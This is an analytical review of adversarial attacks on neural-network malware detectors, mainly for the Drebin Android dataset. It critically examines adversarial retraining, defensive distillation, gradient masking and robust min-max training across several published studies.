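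The same tests show how much the attack's success rate can vary between similar networks. One series used networks trained only on the features that carried the least information about whether an app was malware. The attack succeeded 87.6% of the time against the network with about 800 of these features and 70.1% of the time against the one with about 1,050. Much of this 17-point gap seems more likely to have come from differences in training than from the extra 250 features, which were chosen because they were among the least informative in the dataset.

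### What Grosse and colleagues said about the limits

Grosse and colleagues noted that they had tried only one round of retraining. They wrote that, ideally, one would repeatedly craft new altered apps against the latest retrained network and train it on those. They also thought the method of Goodfellow and colleagues was worth trying, which builds adversarial examples into the training loss and so provides an unlimited supply of new ones.

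In 2017 they added that the increase to 79% probably occurred because the network, trained on too many altered apps, overfit to the particular kind of change that the attack makes. They also warned that retraining protects only against the kinds of change seen in training. This is plausible, given how few distinct features the attack adds.

Overfitting doesn't fully explain the increase in evasion, though. The second attack made the same kind of change as the first, so a network that had overfitted to that change should have resisted it at least as well as before. The network may have begun to rely more on other signs of benign software to tell the altered malware from benign apps with the same features, and the attack could then add those signs instead.

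They blamed the bad results at the lower ratios on too many altered apps. At ratio 0.5, where 20 and 100 altered apps made almost no difference, they suggested that the network fits its original malware very closely and needs more altered apps before it generalises. Both explanations could be true, but they didn't test either, and chance variation between networks could produce the same pattern.

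Their last caveat was that an attacker who knows about a defence may be able to exploit that knowledge. The second attack used the retrained network's own gradients but kept the same search rule and limits as the first. An attacker who searched for better combinations of features, or added more features, might get well over 67% of the detected malware past the retrained network.

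## Defensive distillation on the same networks

Grosse and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, a defence from image recognition that trains a new network of the same shape on the first network's output probabilities. It lowered the misclassification rate far more than retraining did. At a malware ratio of 0.4, the rate fell by about 25 percentage points, from 64.01% to 38.5%, compared with six points in their main retraining example. The drop is weak evidence of robustness. Distillation made the networks worse at detecting unmodified malware, and on images it stopped the attack mainly by making the gradients too small to use.

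### Training on softened labels

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training data with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method to resist adversarial examples. An ordinary label identifies a handwritten digit only as a 7. If the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the second network also learns that this digit looks like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained this way to fit its training data less tightly and to react less to small changes in its input.

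A trained network's probabilities are often too close to 0 and 1 to carry much of this extra information. Distillation therefore divides the final scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

At T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures move the probabilities closer together. Take a malicious app to which a network gives a benign score of 1 and a malicious score of 6:

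| Temperature | Benign probability | Malicious probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 25 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.488 | 0.512 |

The network classifies the app as malware at every temperature because the malicious score is always higher, but at T = 100 it gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

Papernot and colleagues trained their networks in three steps:

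1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with a high temperature in its softmax.
2. Run this network on the training data at the same temperature and record its probabilities as the new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the new labels, again at the same temperature.

The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 and uses the second network to classify new inputs.

### The original results on images

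Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the saliency map attack from their earlier work and let it change up to 112 features of an image. For each temperature, they took 100 images and tried to make the network assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

| Temperature | Attack success on digits | Attack success on photographs |
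|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence seemed to cost very little, since accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

They attributed the result to smaller gradients. Without distillation, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 test photographs. With distillation at T = 100, it was that small for 7,908 of them. They reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and took this to mean that the network had become smoother, so an attacker would have to change an image more to alter its class.

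Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but they argued that distillation would not start an arms race. They reasoned that existing attacks were designed to be close to optimal against any network, and they saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence.

### The results on Drebin

Grosse and colleagues distilled their 200-by-200 networks at a temperature of 10 and ran the same attack on the new networks.

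| Measure | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate, ratio 0.4 | 64.01% | 38.5% |
| Average additions, all three ratios | 13.5 to 14.8 | 14 to 16 |
| Accuracy, all three ratios | 95.9% to 98.4% | 93% to 95% |
| False positive rate, ratio 0.5 | 4% | 6.4% |
| False negative rate, all three ratios | 6.4% to 9.7% | "strong increase", no figure in the text |

The 38.5% was among the best results, and they generally put the rates after distillation at around 40%. Chance is a less likely explanation here than for retraining. The 25-point drop is well outside the sampling error even if they attacked only 500 apps, and it is more than twice the unexplained ten-point gap between their two baseline figures at ratio 0.3. However, they again report only one distilled network per ratio.

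They kept the temperature low because accuracy fell sharply at higher ones, especially above 25. They don't explain the drop, but the softened labels may be the cause. At T = 25, the app in the example above has a malicious probability of 0.55, so a small error by the second network is enough to misclassify it.

Grosse and colleagues thought distillation worked less well on malware than on images, for which they cited an attack success rate of around 5%. That figure matches the result for photographs at T = 100. At T = 10, distillation cut the attack's success rate by 46% on photographs, from 87.89% to 47.56%, and by 40% on Drebin at ratio 0.4. Most of the apparent difference between malware and photographs may therefore come from the temperature, although distillation worked much better on digits than on either at T = 10.

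The strong increase in false negatives is a bigger problem, because those apps drop out of the misclassification rate. Grosse and colleagues plotted the increase without giving numbers in the text, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Since 4.31% of the apps are malware,

accuracy = 1 − 0.9569 × FPR − 0.0431 × FNR

This formula reproduces the accuracy of all three undefended networks to within 0.01 percentage points. The distilled network at ratio 0.5 had a false positive rate of 6.4% and an accuracy of at least 93%, so it missed at most about 20% of unmodified malware.

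The estimate for ratio 0.3 is much worse. Grosse and colleagues write that the false positive rate there "is equivalent", which could mean that it stayed at 1.29% or that it rose by about as much as at ratio 0.5. With an accuracy of at most 95%, the network would have missed at least 87% of unmodified malware in the first case and at least 34% in the second. The published figures are rounded and may contain mistakes, so these estimates could be well off. But a detector that labels every app benign would have an accuracy above 95%, so an accuracy of 93% to 95% doesn't show that a network still catches most malware.

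For ratio 0.4, the paper gives no false positive rate after distillation. If that rate didn't change and accuracy was 95%, the distilled network missed about 45% of unmodified malware, enough to cancel the whole benefit of distillation. Before distillation, the network detected 33.1% of all malware both before and after the attack modified it. If a distilled network detected only 54% of unmodified malware, and still detected the same 33.1% after the attack, the misclassification rate would be 38.5% even though distillation had protected no additional apps. If the false positive rate rose, the same accuracy would mean fewer missed malware apps, and distillation could have improved resistance to this attack.

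### How distillation can stall an attack

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* gave a different explanation for the results on images. During training, the softmax divides the scores by the temperature T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the scores stay large. In the paper's experiment with digits, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

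With only two classes, it is easy to work out what larger scores do to the gradient. Let d = z₀ − z₁ be the benign score minus the malicious score. At temperature 1, the benign probability is

F₀ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and its derivative with respect to d is

dF₀/dd = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² = F₀ · F₁

All the gradients in the worked example of the attack share this slope as a factor. When one of the network's two output probabilities is almost 0, every gradient shrinks by the same proportion, so the order of the features stays the same.

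Suppose distillation only multiplied both scores by 10. The sign of d would not change for any app, altered or not, so the network would classify them all as before. An attacker with exact arithmetic would add the same features in the same order and succeed on the same apps. The network would be no more robust, even though its gradients could be far smaller.

Computers do not use exact arithmetic, and Papernot and colleagues had used 32-bit numbers. The app in the example has a score gap of 5 in favour of malware. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the gap 50:

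| Score gap | F₀ | F₁ as a 32-bit number | F₀ · F₁ | 1 − F₁ after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 |

At a gap of 50, F₁ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a program that calculates the gradient from F₁ and 1 − F₁ gets zero for every feature. Calculating F₀ directly avoids this problem until the gap exceeds about 100, when F₀ also rounds to zero.

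Grosse and colleagues' attack stops when no gradient is positive, so it would then add no features and be recorded as a failure. That result would be misleading, because adding a few features might have been enough to evade the network.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) describes it as a defence destroying the gradients an attack needs instead of reducing the model's error.

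The same formula also shows that, for fixed scores, a higher temperature can make the gradients larger. This contradicts Papernot and colleagues' original argument for distillation, which held that it makes every gradient smaller. At temperature T, the common factor is F₀ · F₁ / T, which for a score gap of 5 rises from 0.0066 at T = 1 to 0.0235 at T = 10. The growth of the scores more easily explains the tiny gradients they measured.

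### Attacks that got past distillation

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the scores by T before the softmax, which turns the gap of 50 in the example back into 5. They also made two minor changes to the attack, combining the derivatives by subtraction instead of multiplication and choosing one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The success rate on digits at T = 100 rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36.4 changed pixels.

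The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. The comparison still provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed in August with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced new attacks that search for the smallest change that will put an image in the target class. The most effective versions work directly with differences between scores, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop them. The attacks succeeded on every digit and photograph tested, with or without distillation. The attack that minimises the number of changed pixels needed to change 16 on average to move a digit into a randomly chosen class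 on an ordinary network, and 19 on a distilled one.

Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old saliency attack failed more often as the temperature rose, which matched what Papernot and colleagues had found. With one of the new attacks, the correlation between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05, so raising the temperature added no protection.

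A transfer attack crafts examples against one model and tries them on another. It can work even when a defense masks gradients, because it needs no gradients from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner crafted digits that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then gave them to a distilled network. All the examples transferred when the wrong class's score was required to exceed the next highest by 40. Transfer between two ordinary networks required a margin of about 20, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

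### Does masking explain the drop on Drebin?

Nobody appears to have tested this. Grosse and colleagues did not report checking for zero gradients or correcting the attack, and Carlini and Wagner worked only with images. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, 2017) and Podschwadt and Takabi later tried distillation on malware detectors, but with other networks, so their results can't answer this question.

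There are good reasons to suspect gradient masking. Grosse and colleagues' attack uses gradients of the softmax output, as did the attack that Papernot and colleagues ran on distilled image networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack on the image networks fails because these gradients vanish.

However, three details make masking less certain on Drebin than on images. The first is the low temperature. If distillation makes the scores ten times larger, a typical gap might grow from 5 to 50, and whether the gradient then rounds to zero depends on how the software calculates it. At T = 100, the same gap would grow to 500, and the gradient would round to zero regardless of how it is calculated.

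Grosse and colleagues also describe the first step differently. They start with their original classifier, apparently trained at T = 1, and raise the temperature only when producing the new labels. A score gap of 5 then gives a malicious probability of 0.622, and a second network trained at T = 10 can match that label with a gap of 5, so training doesn't push the gap toward 50. In the original procedure, the first network also trains at T = 10, so its scores grow and the second network learns to match them. If Grosse and colleagues did what they describe, the second network's scores may hardly have grown. Their trouble with higher temperatures fits this reading, because raising the temperature brings the labels from a network trained at T = 1 very close to one half. The image networks kept their accuracy even at T = 100.

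The number of added features is also evidence against masking as the whole explanation, provided that the average includes failed attacks and counts the features each one actually added. An attack that stalled at the start would then count as 0, and no attack could count as more than 20. Since the average at ratio 0.4 is 16, at most about a fifth of all attacks, or roughly a third of the failed ones, could have stalled at the start. The average sets no such limit if it leaves out failed attacks or counts each one as 20.

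Two experiments could test whether masking explains the drop in the misclassification rate. One would rank features by ∂(z₀ − z₁)/∂xⱼ, which gives the same order as the original attack but leaves out the factor that can vanish. If the misclassification rate on the distilled network rose back towards 64%, masking would explain most of the drop. The other would run the altered apps that had fooled the undefended network through the distilled one. If the distilled network still classified most of them as benign, the low rate would have come from the attack struggling to find evasive apps.

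Neither experiment alone would show how many apps the network could still be made to miss, because the attack can overlook better combinations of features even when the gradients are usable. Carlini and Wagner similarly concluded from the image results that a defence that stops a suboptimal attack won't necessarily stop others, so its designers should find out why the attack failed.

### The defenders' replies

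*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a new test that supported the defence, in the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first paper. The test used the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack's success rate was 88.03% on an ordinary network and below 1.5% on one distilled at T = 100.

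They did not test Carlini and Wagner's modified attack, so the result doesn't answer the objection. The fast gradient sign method also depends on gradients, and a gradient that has rounded to zero has no sign, so the method leaves that pixel unchanged. Carlini and Wagner confirmed in August that the gradients were almost always zero. But distillation still resisted this method when they divided the scores by T, and they could not explain why. Distillation still failed as a defence, because their other attacks had already succeeded on every image.

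By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that defensive distillation "can now be evaded" by transfer attacks from an undefended network and by optimisation attacks such as those of Carlini and Wagner. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, although two years earlier they had argued that smaller gradients were a sign of robustness.

A proposed new version of defensive distillation keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for outliers. The first network classifies each training image about 20 times with dropout switched on, which makes its scores vary. The more they vary, the more of the label's probability goes to the outlier class, and the rest goes to the correct class. The second network trains on these labels and can then reject an unfamiliar input instead of assigning it to an ordinary class.

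On digits, the new version was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered images. It recognised or rejected many altered digits when the changes were small, but its protection weakened as the changes grew. Attacks through a substitute network worked about as well as direct ones, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask gradients. They called their evaluation preliminary and did not test the new version on malware.

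## Repeat experiments by the same authors and by others

In 2017 the same researchers retrained a Drebin network with several hundred times as many altered apps, and the attack still fooled the new network about as often. Other groups tested adversarial training and distillation on other malware detectors, with results ranging from strong protection to none. Each study changed the features, the attack or the training method, so none is an exact repeat.

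### A separate class for altered apps

Adversarial training normally labels altered malware as malware. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead put altered inputs in a separate class. Their Drebin network has three outputs, for benign apps, malware and outliers, so a defender can reject any app classified as an outlier. They reasoned that altered inputs must differ statistically from the training data, since the network would otherwise classify them correctly, and that a network could learn this difference. A statistical test supported this idea by distinguishing groups of 50 altered Drebin apps from ordinary apps in all 200 trials.

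The Drebin experiment had four steps:

1. Reduce each app to 955 features and train a 200-by-200 network on nine-tenths of the apps.
2. Run a saliency attack on this network to produce altered versions of the training apps.
3. Train a new network on the original and altered apps together. Altered apps make up a third of each batch and carry the outlier label.
4. Attack the new network with the remaining tenth of the apps. An attack succeeds only if the network puts the altered app in neither its correct class nor the outlier class.

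This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier experiment. The test apps are separate from the training apps, and the network can learn from altered versions of about 116,000 apps instead of at most 250. But the researchers still crafted all the altered training apps against the original network and made no new ones while training the new network.

They also gave the attacker more freedom by letting the attack change any feature and ignoring whether an altered app would still run. In 2016, the attack could only add manifest features.

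Before retraining, the attack succeeded on 99.991% of apps and changed 2.3 features on average. If this rate comes from a single run, it can't be for malware alone. One failure among all 5,560 malicious apps in Drebin would already lower the rate to 99.982%, so the researchers must have attacked more than 10,000 apps, including many benign ones that they made look malicious. Malware authors have no reason to do this, and the paper gives no separate rate for malware.

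The new network did very differently depending on where the altered apps came from:

| Network used to craft the altered apps | Altered apps that fooled the new network | Altered apps it classed as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 0.8% | 98.6% |
| A substitute with its own outlier class | 35.8% | 47.1% |
| The new network itself | "no increase in robustness", no figure given | no figure given |

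The new network had trained on apps altered to fool the original one, so the 0.8% shows that it had learned to recognise that kind of change, even in apps it hadn't seen. The figure alone overstates how well the defence works, because when the researchers attacked the new network directly, using its gradients, they found other changes that fooled it.

The 35.8% is the share of altered apps that fooled the network when the attacker knew about the defence but couldn't see the network's weights. To simulate this, the researchers trained a substitute on the same data, also with an outlier class, and attacked that. Such an attacker succeeds about 45 times as often as one who uses the original network. A malware author would rarely have the defender's exact training data, so a real transfer attack might do worse.

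Retraining raised the average number of changes the attack needed from 2.3 to as many as 5.8, which Grosse and colleagues describe as a 150% increase in the attacker's effort. The increase is probably real. Failed attacks may have inflated the average in 2016, but here there were too few to have much effect. Still, the increase is only three or four features, and 5.8 is well below the 20 additions that the original experiments allowed. They don't report how many of the added features were manifest entries, which are easy to add.

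The defence also reduced accuracy on unmodified apps only slightly, by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 97.7%. However, because so little of the data was malware, the false negative rate could have risen by almost five percentage points even with this small drop in accuracy.

The researchers wondered whether the defence had failed because the attack was too good, so they built a deliberately worse one, which initially needed 6.6 changes on average. After they trained a network on apps altered by this attack, the same attack could no longer fool it, even when allowed to change 90 of the 955 features. They don't report trying the better attack on this network, which may still have been evadable with far fewer than 90 changes.

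The paper concedes in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation defeat the outlier class, though they take more computation. The evidence is from Carlini and Wagner (2017), who rebuilt the defence for handwritten digits in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. It flagged 98.5% of the examples they crafted against an undefended network. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. The gap between the defence's performance on old and new attacks is therefore not limited to Drebin or to yes-or-no features.

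### Podschwadt and Takabi's comparison of defences

Podschwadt and Takabi tested twelve attacks and four defences and concluded that only adversarial training gave significant protection. Their defence results appear to come from a small dataset of app permissions, although the heading refers to all the networks. The attack success rates for the undefended network match those they give elsewhere for the permissions data. For example, saliency-guided addition succeeds 100% of the time on the permissions data, compared with 32.8% on their version of Drebin.

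The permissions dataset has 398 apps, half of them malware, and 330 features. Podschwadt and Takabi kept a quarter of the apps for testing, which would include about 50 malicious ones. Most of their rates are consistent with 51 malicious test apps. For instance, 27.5% is 14 out of 51 and 3.9% is 2 out of 51. One app therefore changes a rate by about two percentage points.

They also used a more thorough kind of adversarial training than one-round retraining. Throughout training, they altered malware to raise the current network's loss as much as possible and trained the network on the altered samples. They made these changes with a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several steps and then rounds each feature to 0 or 1.

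The table gives the share of malware that each network classified as benign. These rates apparently include malware that the network missed even without an attack.

| Attack | Undefended | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| Gradient sign with rounding, as used in training | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Saliency-guided addition | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
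| Saliency-guided removal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating removal and addition | 100% | 100% | 25.5% |
| Additions chosen by a generator network | 77.1% | 95.8% | 62.5% |

The drop from 100% to 27.5% for saliency-guided addition is much too large to be sampling error. With 51 apps, the 95% confidence interval around 27.5% is about 15% to 40%. The network had trained on a different attack, so this result is better evidence than a test with the training attack would be. This test also ran a fresh attack on the defended network, unlike the test that gave 0.8% on Drebin.

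However, Podschwadt and Takabi don't report a false positive rate for the adversarially trained network. It missed 2.7% of unmodified malware, compared with 11.7% for the undefended network, which could mean that it detected malware better or that it flagged more apps overall.

Adversarial training did not help against the attack that removes features. Podschwadt and Takabi put less weight on this result because a malware author who removes a feature may have to rewrite the app to keep it working. That seems reasonable, particularly for permissions. A detector that uses only permissions will probably classify an app that requests almost none as benign, but such an app may also be unable to do any harm.

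The attack that alternates between removing and adding features succeeded only 25.5% of the time, apparently because its rule forced half its changes to be additions. An attacker allowed to do both could choose only to remove features, which works 100% of the time. If both attacks had the same limit on changes, the measured rate is about 75 points below what an attacker could achieve with the permitted changes.

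Distillation at a temperature of 10 gave almost no protection and made some weaker attacks more successful. The success rate of one attack, which had worked no better than leaving the malware unchanged, rose from 11.7% to 100%. Saliency-guided addition also still succeeded 100% of the time against two other defences, a group of three networks and a network that ignores a random set of features for each app.

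But a 100% success rate does not rule out a small benefit from distillation. The attack could change up to 25 features and needed 13.6 on average against the undefended network. If distillation had raised that average to 20, the success rate would still have been 100%. The paper gives no average for the defended networks.

Distillation made the detector useless on a version of Drebin reduced to 500 features. Podschwadt and Takabi report a false positive rate of 1.0, which means the network called every benign app malware. They may have meant the false negative rate, because they add that this made evasion attacks superfluous, and an attacker needs no attack if the network calls everything benign. That reading also fits the one possible cause they suggest, the small share of malware in Drebin, which would tend to push a network towards the benign class.

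### Detectors that watch programs run

Stokes and colleagues studied Windows programs. An anti-malware engine ran each file in an emulator and logged the text the file unpacked in memory and the system calls it made. They chose 50,000 yes-or-no features from these logs, then condensed them into 4,000 inputs for networks with one to four hidden layers.

Their dataset was much larger than Drebin and had no exact duplicates, because they kept only one file for each distinct feature vector. This left 2,373,671 of 4.5 million files, and they tested on 580,756 that the networks had not trained on. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, a later conference version of the study by Stokes, Wang and colleagues, also reports error rates with the duplicates left in. These were below 0.5%, compared with more than 1.1% without duplicates, so the duplicates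 had cut the measured error rate by more than half.

The attacks used full knowledge of the networks and changed up to 20 features. They removed signs of malware, added signs of benign software, or alternated between the two, choosing features by gradient or at random. Stokes and colleagues altered only the feature vectors and assumed that an attacker could rewrite the malware to match.

They tested three defences but not adversarial training:

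- Distillation, at temperatures of 2 and 10.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training so that small changes to the input should have less effect.
- An ensemble of three or five networks, which calls a file malware if most of its members do.

The ensembles did best. Distillation came second, and weight decay was no better than no defence. Stokes and colleagues published the attack success rates only as charts, without exact figures. For networks with one hidden layer, the charts run up to 30% without a defence and 15% after distillation at a temperature of 10. For networks with four hidden layers, they run up to 12% without a defence and 14% after distillation, so distillation probably helped little there, if at all. An undefended network with four hidden layers seems to have been at least as hard to evade as a distilled network with one.

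The two versions of the paper describe distillation differently. The 2017 version emphasises that a higher temperature makes evasion much harder. The conference version reaches the same ranking but says distillation "was not that effective" on this data and that no defence was completely effective.

The success of the ensembles is also uncertain. Stokes and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every network in the ensemble, but they don't explain how the attack combined the networks' gradients. A poor method would have missed files that a better one could have got past the majority vote. Podschwadt and Takabi's ensemble of three networks gave no protection against saliency-guided addition, although their much smaller dataset could also explain the difference.

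*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019), a study from the security company McAfee, tested both retraining and distillation on Windows programs described by 491 system calls. The researchers altered malware to evade a substitute network and added some of it to the detector's training data. The detection rate on the rest rose from 30.4% to 93.1%. This test resembles the one that gave 0.8% on Drebin, because the altered malware for training and testing came from the same attack on the same substitute. The researchers report no new attack on the retrained detector.

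Distillation at a temperature of 50 raised the detection rate for altered malware from 30.4% to 57.7%, but the distilled detector also flagged 57.3% of unmodified malware and 57.2% of clean files. It could no longer distinguish malware from clean software, so the higher rate does not reflect greater robustness.

### Why the results differ

The outlier-class experiment makes it unlikely that retraining did so little in 2016 only because the researchers used too few altered apps. Podschwadt and Takabi's successful experiment differed mainly in that they kept crafting new examples against the current network. This plausibly explains their better result, but their data was also different. A network with 330 permission features leaves an attacker few replacements once the most useful additions stop working, whereas the full Drebin data offers more than 230,000 manifest features. Only testing both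 training methods on the same data could separate these explanations.

The attacker's extra freedom may also explain part of the failure in 2017, because the attack could now change the code features that seem to have partly protected the original networks. The smaller feature set may also have helped the attack, as Grosse and colleagues had found that cutting features usually made their networks more vulnerable. The outlier class might therefore have helped somewhat against an attack limited to adding manifest features, but the researchers didn't test this.

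Distillation lowered the attack's success rate by about 25 percentage points on Drebin in 2016, had no visible effect on the permissions data, and helped mainly the shallow networks in the Windows study. These differences are partly due to how often the attack succeeded without distillation. Its success rate on the undefended Windows networks was already too low to leave much room for a 25-point drop, while the attack on the permissions data was so strong that a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

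The results also differ on how much distillation harms ordinary detection. At a temperature of 10, distillation seriously harmed detection on Drebin in both studies that tried it, but did little harm on the permissions data and the Windows data of Stokes and colleagues. Malware makes up 4.3% of Drebin and 44% to 50% of the other two datasets, so class imbalance is a likely cause. It can't be the only one, because Huang and colleagues had a balanced training set and their distilled detector still failed. They used a temperature of 50, and in the 2016 experiments accuracy fell sharply above 25.

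On the permissions data, the saliency attack still evaded the distilled network with every malicious app at a temperature of 10, so vanishing gradients can't have stopped it there. This makes gradient masking a little less likely to explain the 2016 drop at the same temperature, though the networks and features were too different to rule it out.

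## Why one round of retraining does not amount to robust training

Adversarial training did little to protect the Drebin networks against evasion in 2016, but it greatly reduced evasion in Podschwadt and Takabi's experiment, where they kept crafting new adversarial examples during training. The mathematics of robust training gives a reason to expect this difference and explains why an attack's success rate can fall even when the network has become no harder to evade.

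### The min-max problem

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe robust training as a min-max problem, in which the defender chooses the weights that minimise the loss under the worst change the attacker may make. Al-Dujaili and colleagues applied this objective to Windows malware in 2018. For a malware detector, it can take this form:

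min over θ of [ Σ L(θ, x, benign) + Σ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, malicious) ]

The first sum runs over the benign apps and the second over the malware. θ stands for the network's weights, L for the training loss, and A(x) for all versions of app x that the attacker may produce. Only the malware is altered, because developers of benign apps have no reason to disguise them. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) split the sum in the same way in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*.

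In the Drebin experiments, A(x) contains every version of x with at most 20 added manifest features and nothing removed, which is about 10⁸⁹ versions. The saliency-guided attack adds one feature at a time and tries the result after each addition, so it tries at most 20 of them.

With the usual loss, −ln F₁, the network misses an altered app only if the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. A worst-case loss below that guarantees that no allowed set of additions will get the app past the network, however the attacker searches. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over all the malware, at most about 10% of it can evade detection. That 10% includes malware that the network misses without any attack, because A(x) also contains the unaltered app.

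### What one round leaves out

| | Min-max problem | One-round retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | all the malware in the training data | 20, 100 or 250 apps |
| Changes to each app | the worst of about 10⁸⁹ sets | one set, found by greedy search |
| End of the search | at the highest loss | at the first evasion |
| Weights under attack | the current weights | the weights before retraining |
| Length of training | until the worst-case loss stops falling | one pass over one batch |

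The worst change to an app depends on the network's weights. The worst-case loss for one app is the largest of about 10⁸⁹ ordinary losses, one for each altered version. If one version is clearly the worst, it stays the worst after a small enough change in the weights, so a small training step against it lowers the worst-case loss. After a larger change, a different version may be the worst, and further training on the old one may not help. Mądry and colleagues justify training on worst-case images with Danskin's theorem, a more general form of this argument. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for ReLU networks or approximate attacks, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily in their experiments.

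Robustness also depends on which altered examples the network is trained on. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes to every pixel, its error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2%, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that training against the one-step gradient sign method gave no robustness to a multi-step attack when the permitted changes were large. They explain that the network overfits to the very restricted set of examples the one-step method produces. Retraining on the Drebin adversarial examples may have had a similar problem, since the attack used only 89 different features.

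### Retraining a small detector

An invented detector with four features shows how the attack can replace a feature that has stopped working. The detector's benign score minus its malicious score is

d = −2A + 3B + 2.9C + 2.5D

and it classes an app as malware when d is negative. The app has feature A, which comes from its malicious code, and its author may add B, C and D. Without additions, d is −2. The attack adds B, which has the largest weight, and stops because d is now 1.

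The defender labels the altered app as malware and takes one training step. For this detector, a step of size 1 subtracts the benign probability F₀ from the weight of every feature in the altered app. F₀ is 0.73 here, so the weight of A goes from −2 to −2.73 and the weight of B from 3 to 2.27. With B added, d is now −0.46, so the detector catches the app. But the weight of C is still 2.9, so adding C instead gives d = 0.17, and the app again evades detection with a single addition.

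The table shows what happens if the defender keeps attacking the latest detector and retraining it. There are seven ways to add one or more of the three features.

| Rounds | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Fresh attack adds | Sets that evade, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.50 | B | 7 |
| 1 | −2.73 | 2.27 | 2.90 | 2.50 | C | 5 |
| 2 | −3.27 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.50 | D, C | 4 |
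| 3 | −4.10 | 2.27 | 1.53 | 1.67 | B, D, C | 1 |
| 4 | −4.90 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.87 | nothing works | 0 |

Retraining helps from the first round, partly because it makes A stronger evidence of malware, which works against every set of added features. The attack's success rate doesn't show this improvement, because the app still evades detection until the fourth round. Testing the detector only on the app with B added would wrongly suggest that one round had solved the problem.

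The attack stops at the first evasion, which also slows the defender down. If it instead added all three features to maximize the loss, each training step would lower all three weights, and no set of these features would evade the classifier after two rounds.

The example leaves out benign apps, which make the real problem harder. A benign app with all four features has the same vector as the fully altered malware, so no detector can classify both correctly. Training on benign apps with some of these features also raises the weights again. Mądry and colleagues found that small image networks trained against a strong attack could assign every image to the same class. A malware detector could fail similarly by flagging every app.

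### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

An attack can miss evasive versions of an app, so its success rate may be too low. Let R be the share of detected malware that some allowed set of additions would get past the network, and M the share for which the attack finds such a set. Then

M = R − G

where G is the share that could evade detection but for which the attack finds no way. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this kind of gap "obscurity" in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. In Grosse and colleagues' example, M fell from 73% to 67%. R may have fallen by six points, or G may have risen by six points while R stayed the same. R could even have risen, if G rose by more.

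Attacking more apps reduces the sampling error in M, but it doesn't remove G, the amount by which M is too low. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test error, which is not biased in either direction.

A defended network can be much less accurate under a strong attack than under a weak one. Several defended image classifiers were tested with an attack that estimates the effect of changes to the input without using gradients. One defence, PixelDefend, had appeared to keep accuracy at 75% under attack, but this attack reduced it to below 10%. Accuracy with another defence fell from 75% to zero. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method stayed at about 47%, so its earlier result had not depended on a weak attack.

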